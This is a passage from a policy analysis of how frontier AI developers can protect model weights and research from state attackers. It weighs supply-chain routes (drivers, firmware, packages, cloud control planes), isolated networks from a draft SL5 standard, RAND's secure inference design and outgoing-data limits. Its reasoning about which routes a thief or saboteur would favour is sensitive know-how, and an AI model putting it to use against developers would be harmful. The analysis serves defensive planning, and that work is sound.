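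The ranking for theft depends heavily on what the state wants to steal. If it wants research rather than weights, developer services and packages should both rise to a high rating, since code hosts and engineers' laptops hold much of the research. Control planes would stay high because a company's identity service often gives access to its email and documents. All three would be equally useful, so the attacker would probably start with whichever takes the fewest resources to compromise.

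Who owns the machines matters almost as much. If a developer trains in its own data centres, as Google and Meta mostly do, a public cloud's control plane drops to a low rating as a target for stealing unreleased weights. The developer still has its own control plane, but an attacker who breaks into it reaches only that developer. Drivers, packages and developer services then rate equally as targets for theft.

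If the victim had good backups that nobody could alter through the control plane, the control plane would drop to medium as a sabotage target, leaving drivers as the only top-ranked class. For lasting access, drivers also rate high, but only if the attacker can stay inside a chip vendor, because each of the vendor's updates will then restore the attacker's access.

### The isolated network in the SL5 draft

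Adopting the draft SL5 standard would change these ratings more than any adjustment to them would. In it, Thiergart and colleagues propose putting a developer's most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. This network contains smaller areas, called Weight Enclaves, which hold the model weights and the machines that use them. The isolated network can link several buildings, but each enclave must stay within one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

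Isolation prevents an attacker from commanding the cluster through the public cloud's control plane. It also cuts off hosted developer services that reach in from outside, and blocks most malware of the kind that spread through packages in 2026. But the developer still has to bring in software, hardware and training data. The draft requires staff to hold outside data in a separate area until it passes screening, but according to the draft, current screening can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker's data. Suppliers of training data, such as Mercor, therefore become more important to an attacker, although they aren't in any of the five classes.

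Machines inside an enclave can run only programs on an approved list. The developer has to test and sign each program first, and nobody may write code interactively there. Outside the enclaves the rules are looser, so that researchers, or AI models doing research, can run experiments in confined areas with few privileges. The approved-code rule would stop most poisoned packages, because the newest version of a package would no longer be accepted automatically. The rule is much weaker against a tampered driver from the real vendor. The enclave needs a driver, so the developer will approve one, and the developer's tests may miss tampering that the vendor also missed.

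The third measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the limit, but it would have to be strict. For example, making the theft of a 2-terabyte model take ten years would require a limit of about 50 kilobits per second. If each token takes about 4 bytes, that allows about 1,600 tokens a second, enough for roughly 30 people or AI agents reading answers at 50 tokens a second each. Compressing the answers would raise that number several-fold, but compressing the model would also speed up the theft several-fold.

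This works only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate outgoing traffic, and the draft says that a developer needs other controls if they aren't. It suggests reducing that traffic, for example by removing a model's working notes from its answers or by keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. But at 50 kilobits per second, an attacker could still extract 300 megabytes of research code and documents in about 13 hours. Much of the research would be outside the enclaves anyway, protected only by the isolation of the wider network.

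The design has serious drawbacks. Anything too big for the limit has to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible. The public can't reach anything on the isolated network, so a developer couldn't use it to serve ordinary customers. Its main purpose is to protect models a developer uses to automate its own AI research. Once the developer released a model, it would have to keep a copy of the weights somewhere less protected, where control planes would matter again as targets.

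### RAND's design for secure inference

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a narrower design, for purpose-built sites that run trained models but don't train them. RAND intends the sites to withstand attacks by the most advanced states, and says operators could build them now with proven technology.

The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. A site presumably needs a path each way to take in questions and send out answers, but an intruder couldn't use a single connection both to give orders and to collect the results. RAND also uses formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design follows its stated rules. Such a proof can rule out a whole class of mistakes, provided the manufactured hardware matches the design.

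The operator does not update the software after installing it. Tampered updates that a supplier releases later therefore have no effect, and an attacker would have to compromise the driver or firmware before installation. Flaws in the software also stay unpatched, but this matters less at a site that outsiders can hardly reach.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026) reach a similar result by a different method. They began with the losses a data centre must prevent and removed every feature it could do without. The result is a custom system with fixed software, no networking, few staff on site and strict limits on what physically enters. Its users have to tolerate delays and interruptions. Comer and Young also conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

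That conclusion may be right about attackers in the highest category, but few companies could do business this way. RAND recommends its sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions limit wider use. Such sites would protect a government's copy of a frontier model much better than they would protect the model's developer.

| Measure | What it mostly closes | What it leaves |
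|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Public cloud control planes, hosted developer services, and malware that needs the internet | Anything that staff bring in, including drivers, firmware and training data |
| Approved-code rule | Packages and tools that the developer hasn't tested | Tampering that tests miss, especially in products with a vendor's genuine signature |
| Limit on outgoing data | Theft of a whole model over the network, through any class | Sabotage, small thefts, and people who carry drives out |
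| One-way links | Using one connection for both orders and results | Harmful data that travels in the permitted direction |
| Fixed software | Tampered updates after installation | Tampering before installation, and flaws nobody has fixed |

### Why drivers, firmware and hardware remain

A model can't run without a chip, a driver and firmware, so pruning dependencies can't remove them. The defences also depend on such components. A machine relies on its own firmware to check its approved list correctly, and a data diode also comes from a supplier.

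Thiergart and colleagues require developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, and to confirm that each one keeps the host out of its memory and rejects unsigned firmware. These tests should catch a protection that doesn't work, but probably not altered firmware that the manufacturer had unknowingly signed.

The draft has a better defence for traffic between buildings, which has to pass through two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier. If an attacker had an independent 0.3 chance of defeating each device, it would have a 0.09 chance of defeating both. If a developer instead ran its model on two kinds of chip, either of which could expose the weights, the same odds would give the attacker a 0.51 chance of defeating at least one. Using several suppliers makes theft harder only when the attacker has to get past all of them. There is no obvious way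 to put two chip drivers in series, because one driver has to control the chip.

In a well-isolated cluster, a compromised driver would be far more useful to a saboteur who had planned the damage in advance than to a thief. Isolation should therefore push states from theft through suppliers towards sabotage, or towards recruiting the people who carry drives between enclaves.

Developers could also look for sabotage after it has happened. Anthropic says in *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its security targets, that it has built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. It says it has also begun to sign all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one harmless fault. These measures should make it harder to replace or alter a finished model unnoticed. They couldn't help if the attacker had corrupted the weights during training, because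 the answers would still come from the weights the developer expected.

### What to pay for first

In May, Anthropic (2026) chose to make many smaller improvements before attempting network isolation, reasoning that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link". It set a target of July 2027 for most of these improvements and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

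An example supports that choice. Suppose a state has a 20% chance of success through packages, 10% through a control plane and 2% through a driver. If it can try all three, its overall chance is 29%. Eliminating the driver route would reduce this only to 28%, but halving the risk from packages would reduce it to 21%. If the state could try only one route, halving the risk from packages would cut its chance from 20% to 10%. Further spending on packages alone would then achieve nothing, because the state could use the control plane instead.

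Measures that work whichever supplier the attacker has compromised are better still. Limiting outgoing data and requiring a second person to approve access to weights both make theft harder by every route. They are most practical around stored weights and training clusters, where little data needs to leave. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, points out that a checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, so developers should protect checkpoint storage as strictly as the weights themselves.

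Credentials and packages come next, since they are the easiest ways in. Separate devices for administrators, fixed package versions and a delay before installing new ones cost little by a frontier developer's standards, and they also protect research. In its work on algorithmic insights, RAND thinks that the measures for its lower levels of protection resemble industry practice, and that many frontier developers might already have them. Two OpenAI laptops were unprotected in May, which is a reason to check that every machine has these measures.

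The Foundation for American Innovation would also put the management network among a data centre's most critical systems. The think tank advises operators to isolate this network, monitor it where they can, and vet the companies that provide their firmware. These measures are probably the best early spending against firmware attacks, because they also limit what an intruder can do after getting in another way.

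Developers can't vet suppliers they don't know about. IAPS wants the US Department of Commerce to map the supply chains of AI data centres and to discourage operators from buying Chinese components. A map would help developers vet suppliers from any country. Avoiding Chinese components would still leave operators exposed to attacks through suppliers based elsewhere, such as the Chinese operations against CCleaner and ASUS.

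Chip vendors belong at both ends of the list because asking them for better memory isolation gives a developer little immediate protection, but the developer has to ask now to have any chance of getting it in a few years. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that on the present path, developers will probably not have that ability before AI can automate AI research.

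Anthropic's position has changed since May. By 19 October, it had built prototypes of isolated environments to measure how much they slowed its staff. It planned to run some models in isolation "in the near future", although it had postponed the physical security to match. If other developers do the same, a state has a reason to act before the isolated systems are ready, either by stealing weights or, if it plans to sabotage those systems, by compromising the chip and firmware suppliers.
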